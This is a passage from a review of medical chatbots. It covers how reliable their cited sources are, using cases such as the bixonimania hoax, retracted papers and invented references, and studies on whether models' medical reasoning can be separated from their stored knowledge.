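Telling a model where a text came from helps only if the source is reliable and the answer reports it correctly. A chatbot can accurately repeat a bad source, or it can cite a good source that doesn't support its claim. Comparing the claim with the linked page will catch only the second error, because a bad source may contain exactly what the chatbot reported.

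### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids in people who look at screens too much. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed).

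Anyone who read the preprints would have known they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls writing in the methods section that the whole paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

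In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these replies answered direct questions about bixonimania, a word that hardly anyone except the team had used. Others answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which is more worrying because the user had not mentioned the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, though, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

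She designed the experiment to show students how text from the web enters a model's training data. But the first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so at least some of the April replies probably came from web search. If so, retrieval supplied the false fact, and a model answering from memory could not have repeated it.

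The disease also appeared in a medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, described bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the problem and cited the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and says that the authors disagreed with the retraction.

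The preprint server has removed both papers, and several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026. A search for bixonimania now finds many articles about the hoax, so the correct answers don't show that the chatbots have become better at recognising fake research, which would have to be tested with a new fake disease.

The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat an obvious fake, but not how often they do. A viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but according to the newsletter aicentral, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

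### Retracted studies

Few patients will ask about a hoax disease, but journals regularly retract real medical papers for serious errors or fraud. A retracted paper often stays online, where a search can still find it, and a model may have learned its results before the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models were given each title and abstract but could not search the web. Depending on the model, they wrongly said that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They also rarely called a valid paper retracted, making only 55 such errors when given the full text of 34,070 articles. If a model almost never calls a paper retracted, its claim that a paper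 is still valid provides very little reassurance.

Search should help, because journals announce retractions publicly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on the ten most cited retracted articles and five of the most recently retracted. For each article, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

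| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted articles that appeared in overviews or lists without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last column matters more for ordinary use, since few people think to ask whether a journal has retracted a paper. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did badly even though they were designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools use databases that don't update often enough to include new retractions. The scoring was strict, and a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted failed the question. Free tools have also changed since mid-2025.

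A tool can also avoid retracted papers by failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low number may not mean that it screens out retracted papers.

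Developers could prevent many of these errors without improving the model. Labenbacher and colleagues chose their articles from Retraction Watch's database of retractions. A retrieval program could check each paper it finds against such a database and remove or label the retracted ones before the model reads them.

### Good and bad web pages

Health web pages vary in quality, though most are neither hoaxes nor retracted papers. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck and colleagues (2025) tested whether restricting a search to trusted sites improves the answers. They put 130 neurology questions to three versions of Perplexity, a service that searches the web before answering. Each version answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only two websites, those of the American Academy of Neurology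 and its journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which search had produced them.

The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, from 80% to 88% for the second and from 81% to 89% for the third. This is good evidence that the choice of sources matters, because the models and questions were the same in both conditions. The gain might not be as large elsewhere, because the team based the questions on the academy's own guidelines, so the restriction pointed each search towards the answer. A patient's question might have no answer on either site.

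With the basic version, an answer that cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal had half the odds of a better rating. This is weaker evidence against those pages, because the model may cite them mostly when a question has few good sources.

### References that nobody wrote

Early chatbots often cited papers that did not exist. A model without search can invent a citation by combining a real researcher, a real journal and a plausible title.

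*Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan et al., 2024) tested the references that six chatbots gave in response to ten medical prompts. Each chatbot was asked for ten references per prompt. The score covers six bibliographic details and the reference's relevance to the prompt, and a higher score is worse. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Google's Bard produced no references. Of the 500 references from the other five, 169 (34%) had hallucinated titles and 308 (62%) were not relevant to the prompt.

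SciSpace had one of the best scores in that study, but in a later test by Labenbacher and colleagues it included more unflagged retracted articles than any other tool, so even a tool that cites only real papers can cite unreliable ones.

Newer tools invent fewer references, at least when users ask for short lists. In a 2026 test on heart disease, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references when researchers requested up to ten. When they requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh in a list. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. A model may start inventing references when it can't find any more real ones.

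*Trust, truth and transparency* examined the references in chatbots' answers about surgery. Perplexity's Research mode gave an average of 38.5 references per answer and invented none, but more widely accessible chatbots still invented references at high rates.

Invented references have also reached published biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they are hard to notice because they fit the topic, name real researchers and have plausible dates. It also reports that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, so human authors are not a perfect standard either. Many of those errors are presumably minor, such as a wrong page number, and would not stop a reader from finding the paper.

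### Real pages that do not support the claim

A link can lead to a real page that lacks the information in the answer. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, recorded this separately from invented sources. It also found links to pages that contained the information but were not the pages the chatbot had named.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup to measure how often sources support the claims attached to them. Four of the researchers described an earlier version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), published by the university's AI institute. It works in four stages:

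1. A program generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors on the reference site UpToDate, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. A chatbot answers each question and lists its sources.
3. A language model splits the answer into separate statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources. The statement counts as supported if at least one source in the answer backs it up.

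The researchers then calculate two shares:

statement support = supported statements / all statements

response support = responses with every statement supported / all responses

The final version tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

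These two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain answers. If every answer had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half were. Some answers must therefore have had several unsupported statements, so a reader who found one would have good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

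GPT-4's judgements seem reasonably reliable. In the earlier version, they agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. But an unsupported statement may still be true. In one example, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less of it. The dose might have been right for the older machine, but a reader could not have confirmed it from the source.

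SourceCheckup also doesn't protect against bad sources. It would count "Bixonimania is caused by blue light" as fully supported if the claim linked to one of the preprints.

In the earlier version, GPT-4 with web search did worst on the questions from Reddit, where only 30% of its answers were fully supported. Those questions were the closest to what patients ask. They often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine, so it may be hard to find one page that supports each statement.

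GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its 30% should not be applied to current chatbots. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on something different, whether they find the studies that experts would use. For 20 questions based on new Cochrane reviews, it compares the studies that three chatbots cited with those that the reviews included. On average, a response from GPT-5.5 cited 63% of the included studies, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17%. The chatbots rarely cited studies that the reviewers had considered and rejected.

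A short answer doesn't have to cite every trial, so citing a low share of them doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Leaving one out can still matter when trials disagree, as the two belotrine trials did, because a reader who checked the links would not learn that a trial was missing.

### Whether readers check

Citations can protect readers only if somebody opens them. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described how they check a model's answers. Some relied on their own knowledge, their gut feeling or further questions to the model. Others looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. A doctor can sometimes spot a weak website by its name, but has to open the link to see whether a good website supports the claim. The doctors were describing their own habits, so the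 interviews don't show how often they open links.

Patients are less able to check sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that they may lack the time, medical knowledge or journal access, and that checking is extra work when the chatbot has already given a convenient answer. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that invented references can make an answer seem legitimate and mislead patients who try to verify it.

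Links may plausibly make people trust wrong answers more, but these warnings don't measure the effect. An experiment could measure it by showing people the same wrong answer with and without links and asking whether they would follow it. The bixonimania case is a reason for concern even about experts, because the *Cureus* article passed peer review while citing a paper whose own text stated that it was made up.

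### The US rule on reviewing the basis for advice

US law takes into account whether a professional can check a program's advice. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from the requirements for devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

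- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

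The fourth criterion is therefore a condition for exemption, not a requirement for all medical software. A program that fails it is still a device, which the FDA can regulate.

In non-binding guidance, the FDA recommends several ways to meet the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the program. The software should also point out missing patient information and show how it applied its logic to the patient. A program that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as DailyMed, a US collection of drug labels.

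For belotrine, a program could show the doctor the current label, the cut-off of 30, the patient's eGFR of 25 and the calculation that halves 10 mg to 5 mg. The doctor could check this in under a minute. The same check would take much longer from a list of ten links at the end of an answer.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Its reasoning relies on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. That is sensible, but the only study it cites about this bias is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

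The criterion also depends on what the software is designed to let a doctor do, so a program could meet it even if most doctors never opened a source. The exemption does not cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA considers such software a device and refers its makers to older policies. Covington lists consumer tools and AI among the subjects the new guidance does not address. The guidance therefore does little to settle how the FDA will treat a general chatbot that a patient asks about a dose.

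### Checking one dose

Suppose the woman with an eGFR of 25 asks a chatbot about belotrine again. It tells her to take 10 mg twice a day and links to the drug's label. *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. For a dose, it helps to check the date separately, which makes four steps:

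1. Open the link and confirm that it leads to the document the chatbot named. In this case, it leads to a genuine belotrine label.
2. Check the date and look for a newer version. The linked label is last year's, so she finds the current one on the regulator's website. If the source were a research paper, she would look for a retraction notice.
3. Find the dose in the current document and compare the drug, number, unit and frequency with the chatbot's answer. The current label gives a standard dose of 10 mg twice a day, which seems to match.
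4. Read the surrounding text to see which patients the dose is for. The label halves it for anyone with an eGFR below 30, so her dose should be 5 mg twice a day.

In the fourth step, she also learns that she needs a potassium test after a week, which the chatbot did not mention. She should confirm the dose with a pharmacist or doctor before taking it, since she may have misread the label or have another condition that affects the dose.

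If she had skipped the second step, she would not have caught the mistake with the other three, because halving the old label's 20 mg gives 10 mg, the same as the chatbot's figure.

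## Can medical reasoning be separated from medical knowledge?

The woman with poor kidney function could correct the chatbot's dose just by combining two facts on the label, the standard dose and the rule for halving it. The last of the reasoning-engine argument's four premises is that a model can do the same across medicine, reasoning well from supplied facts without relying on its stored knowledge. This premise would be false if models reasoned badly even when given the right facts, or if they needed stored knowledge to work out which facts to look for.

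### What a search cannot supply

Psychologists have several theories of how doctors reach a diagnosis. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that in all of them the doctor starts with an early impression and revises it as information arrives. In one theory, the impression comes from "illness scripts", which are remembered patterns of how each disease usually appears. These scripts are medical knowledge, but doctors also reason with them.

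*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) describes a 52-year-old man who has had a blocked, crusty nose for several months, along with tiredness and widespread muscle pain. He needs urgent evaluation because he may have granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. The models tested in the paper did not raise this possibility, so they never weighed its risk.

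Someone has to suspect the disease before searching for it, as with the man who developed double vision on ciprofloxacin. Stored knowledge also helps a reader notice what is missing. This disease can damage the kidneys, so a doctor who suspected it would want a urine test. If the notes contain no urine result, a program has no text to retrieve, and only a reader who expects the result will notice that it is missing.

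Thapa and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily hand medical reasoning to a search system, though their own results weaken that conclusion a little. When they gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) two worked examples retrieved from a collection of solved medical questions, its accuracy on questions that require reasoning rose from 36.0% to 43.5%. Telling the model to think step by step, without examples, raised accuracy to 40.7%, so the retrieved examples added only about three more points.

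### Errors that look like bad reasoning

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. Their definition of medical hallucination covers faulty logic as well as false facts. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four models specialised for medicine. The team's statistical test implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

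Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. In a separate survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

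The audit poses a problem for the reasoning-engine argument, which relies on the model to reason over facts supplied from elsewhere. If the physicians were right, a perfect search that filled every gap in knowledge would remove only 28–36% of the remaining hallucinations. The errors left after that may still be few. If the same range applied to a model that is right 97% of the time, it would make reasoning errors in about 2% of its answers.

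Whether the audit could tell a reasoning failure from a missing fact is much less certain. HLTH (2026), a health-industry site, describes a test case about a woman with a dry cough who takes enalapril for her blood pressure. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that often causes a dry cough, but her cough began before her first dose. Models still attributed the cough to the drug, and some advised her to stop taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even after it had worked out that the cough came first. According to *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, avoiding the error required no rare medical knowledge, only a check that the cause came before the effect.

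A physician would reasonably call this a failure of temporal reasoning, but it probably happened because the models had learned the link between ACE inhibitors and coughs too well. If so, relying less on stored knowledge would have helped, as supporters of the reasoning-engine approach recommend. One test case doesn't show how often this happens.

A missing fact can also look like bad reasoning. Suppose the drug belotrine raises potassium only after three weeks of treatment, and a model tells a patient that belotrine can't have caused a rise that appeared in the fourth week because any effect would have shown up in the first. The model may have reasoned badly, or it may never have learned about the delay. A physician can't tell which from the answer alone. Someone would have to ask the model about the delay separately, or supply the fact and see whether the error disappears.

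Yubin Kim and colleagues also had annotators with medical training mark the type and risk of each hallucination in five models' responses to 20 published hospital cases. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% when it put events in order and 18.7% when it interpreted laboratory results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 0.5% and 0.25%, and it did not hallucinate when predicting diagnoses. Ordering events and reporting test results depend heavily on reading the record accurately. Some apparent errors in reasoning about time may therefore be reading errors, which matter just as much when a model has to work from supplied text.

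The comparison of general and medical models doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge either. The paper's medical models include 13-billion-parameter adaptations of Llama, while the general ones include leading commercial models of the time, which may have known more medicine as well as reasoned better. Yubin Kim and colleagues credit both reasoning and the broad knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. If they are right, the comparison counts against the strong form of the argument, that a model should never use its stored knowledge.

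### Separate scores for recall and reasoning

Most medical exams mix questions that test memory with questions that require several steps of reasoning. Thapa and colleagues trained a small language model to sort the questions in 11 widely used test sets into these two types, and it classified only 32.8% as reasoning questions. A high score on these tests therefore mostly reflects recall.

Every reported model scored lower on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% on knowledge and 68.9% on reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, scored 56.9% and 44.8%. *MediQAl*, a set of French medical exam questions, shows a similar but smaller gap, averaging 5.1 percentage points.

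These gaps do not prove that reasoning is the weaker ability, because a question that needs more reasoning usually needs more facts too. One of Thapa and colleagues' reasoning questions asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are contracted. To answer, a model has to know that some farm pesticides cause these symptoms, connect the tractor with pesticides, and know the antidote.

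Suppose a model recalls each necessary fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, and never makes a mistake in reasoning. Its accuracy on a question that needs k facts is

accuracy = 0.9ᵏ

which is 90% for one fact, 81% for two and 73% for three. A gap as large as any of those above could therefore appear in a model with flawless reasoning and an imperfect memory.

The sorting is also rough. The program matched the original labels 81% of the time and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time, so the distinction is partly a matter of opinion. A formula based only on the question's word count matched them 72% of the time.

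Another part of the study suggests that reasoning and knowledge are hard to train separately. Thapa and colleagues took a version of Llama already trained on medical questions and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on hard reasoning questions raised the model's reasoning score from 47.1% to 49.0%, but raised its knowledge score more, from 60.5% to 63.6%. Training on hard knowledge questions instead gave almost the same results, 48.7% for reasoning and 62.7% for knowledge. If recall and reasoning were separate skills, each kind of training should have helped mainly with its own kind of question.

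### Knowing a rule without applying it

Jullien and colleagues looked for cases in which a model has a fact but fails to use it. They gave six models a short clinical description and a statement, and asked whether the description supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Each item came with simpler true-or-false questions about the rule needed to answer it.

In one item, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, and her eGFR is 25. The statement says she can expect better blood sugar control, a lower risk of heart disease and long-term kidney protection. The matching probe says this dose is contraindicated because an eGFR below 30 greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Models marked the probe as true, but some of their answers to the main item did not account for the danger.

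Across all the items, the models averaged 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the main questions. On questions that required combining a drug, a dose and a patient's condition, as in the metformin item, they averaged 4%. They also repeated their errors. On average, 87% of attempts at an item gave the same answer.

A result of 25% is suspiciously low, because random guessing among three options would score about 33%. The models may have understood the options differently from the people who wrote the answer key. In another item, 8 of 20 wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with a cream, and the statement to be judged is that the cream speeds healing. Without a comparison group, this claim is unproven but not shown to be false. The template for these items gives "contradiction" as the right answer, yet the paper elsewhere praises a model for choosing "neutral". The metformin item has a similar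 problem, since a dose can be too dangerous to take and still lower blood sugar. With only ten items in each of four categories, a few disputed answers could change the result substantially.

Some of the errors are hard to attribute to a lack of medical knowledge. In a trial with 70 patients, 20 had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks. Asked whether injection-site pain posed the greatest risk, one model answered yes because it affected the highest percentage of patients. Yet nearly all the models, when probed, agreed that heart attacks were the greater danger.

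The probes also offer some support for retrieval. Each item had one probe that stated the relevant rule correctly, much as a retrieved label would, and one control that misstated or misapplied it. The models usually judged both kinds correctly. But recognising a correct conclusion is easier than reaching one, so a retrieved rule would probably help less than the probes suggest. Jullien and colleagues recommend research on systems that store facts separately from the part that reasons.

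Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through exam questions or recognise familiar answers. They replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that had worked out the original answer should choose the new option, because the original was no longer listed.

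All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each fell by 26 to 37 percentage points, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which fell the most.

The test shows that the original scores depended partly on seeing the right answer among the options, and doctors have no such list when they see patients. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because rejecting every listed option takes more certainty than picking the most plausible one, and a model may be unable to recall an answer that it would recognise. Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions. They also gave the models no text to consult, so their experiment can't show whether scores would fall less if the models were given the relevant facts.

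### Supplying the missing facts

The experiment in *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the premise. It divided the answers to 7,031 questions about medical images into three stages: describing the image, recalling the relevant medical knowledge, and combining the two. For example, a brain scan shows bright fluid. Fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI scans and dark in T1-weighted ones. The scan is therefore T2-weighted.

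The team could replace a model's own version of a stage with a reference version and let the model finish the answer. The table gives the results for four of the 11 models on MedXpertQA, the question set where missing knowledge mattered most.

| Model | Accuracy unaided | With the right knowledge supplied | With the right description and knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 63.1% | 75.3% |
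| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.8% | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.2% | 81.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.0% | 92.5% | 98.5% |

Qwen3.5-4B is a very small model that stores little medical knowledge. Even with the correct description of the image, it made knowledge errors on 54.2% of these questions. When it was also given the right knowledge, it made reasoning errors on only 5.9%, and its accuracy exceeded that of unaided Gemini 3 Flash. It nearly matched Qwen3-VL-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. In this test, at least, a model that had learned little medicine could reason well from facts it was given.

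Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, which seems to contradict the audit by Yubin Kim's team. Part of the difference comes from how each study separates reasoning from knowledge. The reference knowledge in ClinHallu is the specific rule needed to answer the question, so someone has already decided what is relevant before the model begins the last stage. For the man with the crusty nose, deciding what is relevant is most of the task. A physician might call a failure to do so a reasoning error, while Yang and colleagues' method would probably count it as a knowledge error. The tasks also differ, since a question about an image rarely requires a model to track events over weeks.

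The method probably makes the last stage look easier than it is. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference versions, and the team kept only those that led to the correct answer. This would have removed many of the questions that Qwen3.5-Plus got wrong, and some of the remaining reference knowledge may come close to stating the answer. The grader was also a model, although it agreed with two human evaluators on about 90% of the reasoning labels.

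On MedXpertQA, supplying correct knowledge fixed an average of 64% of the models' wrong answers but made 10% of their right answers wrong. The models still had their own descriptions of the image, so some models may have applied a correct rule to something that wasn't in the image.

### The open start of a case

Doctors don't usually receive a patient's facts already sorted by relevance. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases that revealed more information at each step. Each model first had to produce a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms. It then had to choose tests, name a final diagnosis and plan treatment. A model that failed at one step still received the information for the next.

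The models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at listing possible diagnoses early in a case. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

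The 80% figure is easy to misread because a model failed a question if it missed any correct option or included any wrong one. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would get a ten-option question entirely right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). On a measure that apparently gives partial credit, the models' overall accuracy was 81–90%, and their accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points below their accuracy on choosing tests. The models were weakest at the start of a case, but most of their lists of possible diagnoses were probably incomplete or slightly wrong rather than useless.

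Rao and colleagues also gave each model a single score for the whole case. They plotted its accuracy in five areas (the four steps and a group of miscellaneous questions) as a five-sided shape, and divided the area of that shape by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the shape, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy in every area therefore scores the square of that accuracy. Grok 4 had one of the best scores, 0.78, which a model with 88% accuracy in every area would get. Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.64, equivalent to 80% accuracy. The scores look lower than ordinary accuracy mainly because of this squaring.

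The models worked from memory, so the study doesn't show whether a model left a disease off its list because it lacked information about the disease or because it failed to generate it as a possibility. Their success with final diagnoses suggests that they usually had information about the patient's actual disease. Rao and colleagues think the models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. Settling early would cause particular trouble for a model that retrieves its facts, because the early list determines what it searches for.

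Models diagnose better when they have more information about the patient, even if their medical knowledge stays the same. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gave models 104 difficult cases in stages. Claude 3 Opus ranked the right diagnosis first in 42.2% of cases when it had the symptoms and physical examination, and in 54.5% after it also received basic test results. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a 2026 study of people with low back pain, both models gave much better differential diagnoses when they had more than the patient's main complaint. Infections were especially hard to identify from the complaint alone. A chatbot that has only a patient's first message has similarly little information unless it asks questions.

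### What newer models have changed

Many of the worst results above come from models that developers have since replaced, and models trained to reason before answering have consistently done better. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. On the multiple-choice part of *MediQAl*, the gap between reasoning and understanding questions was about 2 percentage points for reasoning models and 5.5 for the others. On open-ended questions, which are closer to what patients ask, the gap exceeded 7 points for both groups.

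Reasoning models are also better at recovering from a bad start. Thapa and colleagues began some of the models' answers with a wrong guess, followed by a remark that the model was unsure and should think more. The score of MedReason, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.3%. This ability matters in diagnosis, where the first impression is often wrong.

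Rao and colleagues included newer models, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the overall score and the others 0.67, but even the best models were weakest at differential diagnosis. The team switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so the test probably underestimates what the models could do in ordinary use.

Doctors' opinions of reasoning models are more favourable than the strictest scores. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a small 2026 study of low back pain, expert clinicians gave the reasoning of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 median ratings between "competent" and "proficient". They still found weaknesses in logical coherence and especially in intuition.

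None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better at every stage. The most recent evidence on reasoning from supplied text comes from ChronoEvo, where even GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave clinically wrong advice despite being shown the new guideline.

For now, it is fairly safe to assume that medical reasoning can be separated from medical knowledge when a person or search system has already found the relevant facts, such as the dosing information on a drug label. The assumption is doubtful when the model has to decide which facts are relevant. Researchers could test it directly by training two models in the same way, but leaving most medical text out of one model's training. They would then give both models the same patient cases and search system. If the model with less medical training did as well as the other on the dose but missed the vasculitis, developers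 would know which kinds of question still need a model with its own medical knowledge.

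## Do specialised clinical search tools beat general models?

Several companies now sell doctors language models that search medical literature, answer from what they find and cite their sources. This is close to using the model as a reasoning engine. If good sources matter more than stored knowledge, these tools should beat general models. Two studies compared them in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

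### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

OpenEvidence is a medical search engine and chatbot for health professionals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026), its content partners include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the American Medical Association, and *JAMA* with its 11 specialty journals. It also licenses the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) also lists Cochrane's reviews. Verified US clinicians can use it for free because it carries advertising.

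In January 2026, OpenEvidence said that more than 40% of US physicians used its tool daily, on average. By September, 1.12 million US clinicians were using it, including nurses and physician assistants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Such figures generally come from the company, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them.

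UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the reference site UpToDate. An individual subscription that includes it costs about $699 a year. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes both tools as using only clinical sources.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies do not disclose the underlying models or how they trained them. OpenEvidence says that a "conductor" program sends each question to one of several models, each specialising in a branch of medicine. If so, the product is more than a general model with a search engine attached. Its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told investors, speaking of patients with several conditions, "There's no sort of search that's going to solve that." He wants to train models on how specialists reason, so even he does not defend the strong form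 of the reasoning-engine argument.

### A win for the general models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) first compared the two tools with general models on public test questions. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on June 12, 2026, with newer models and another test.

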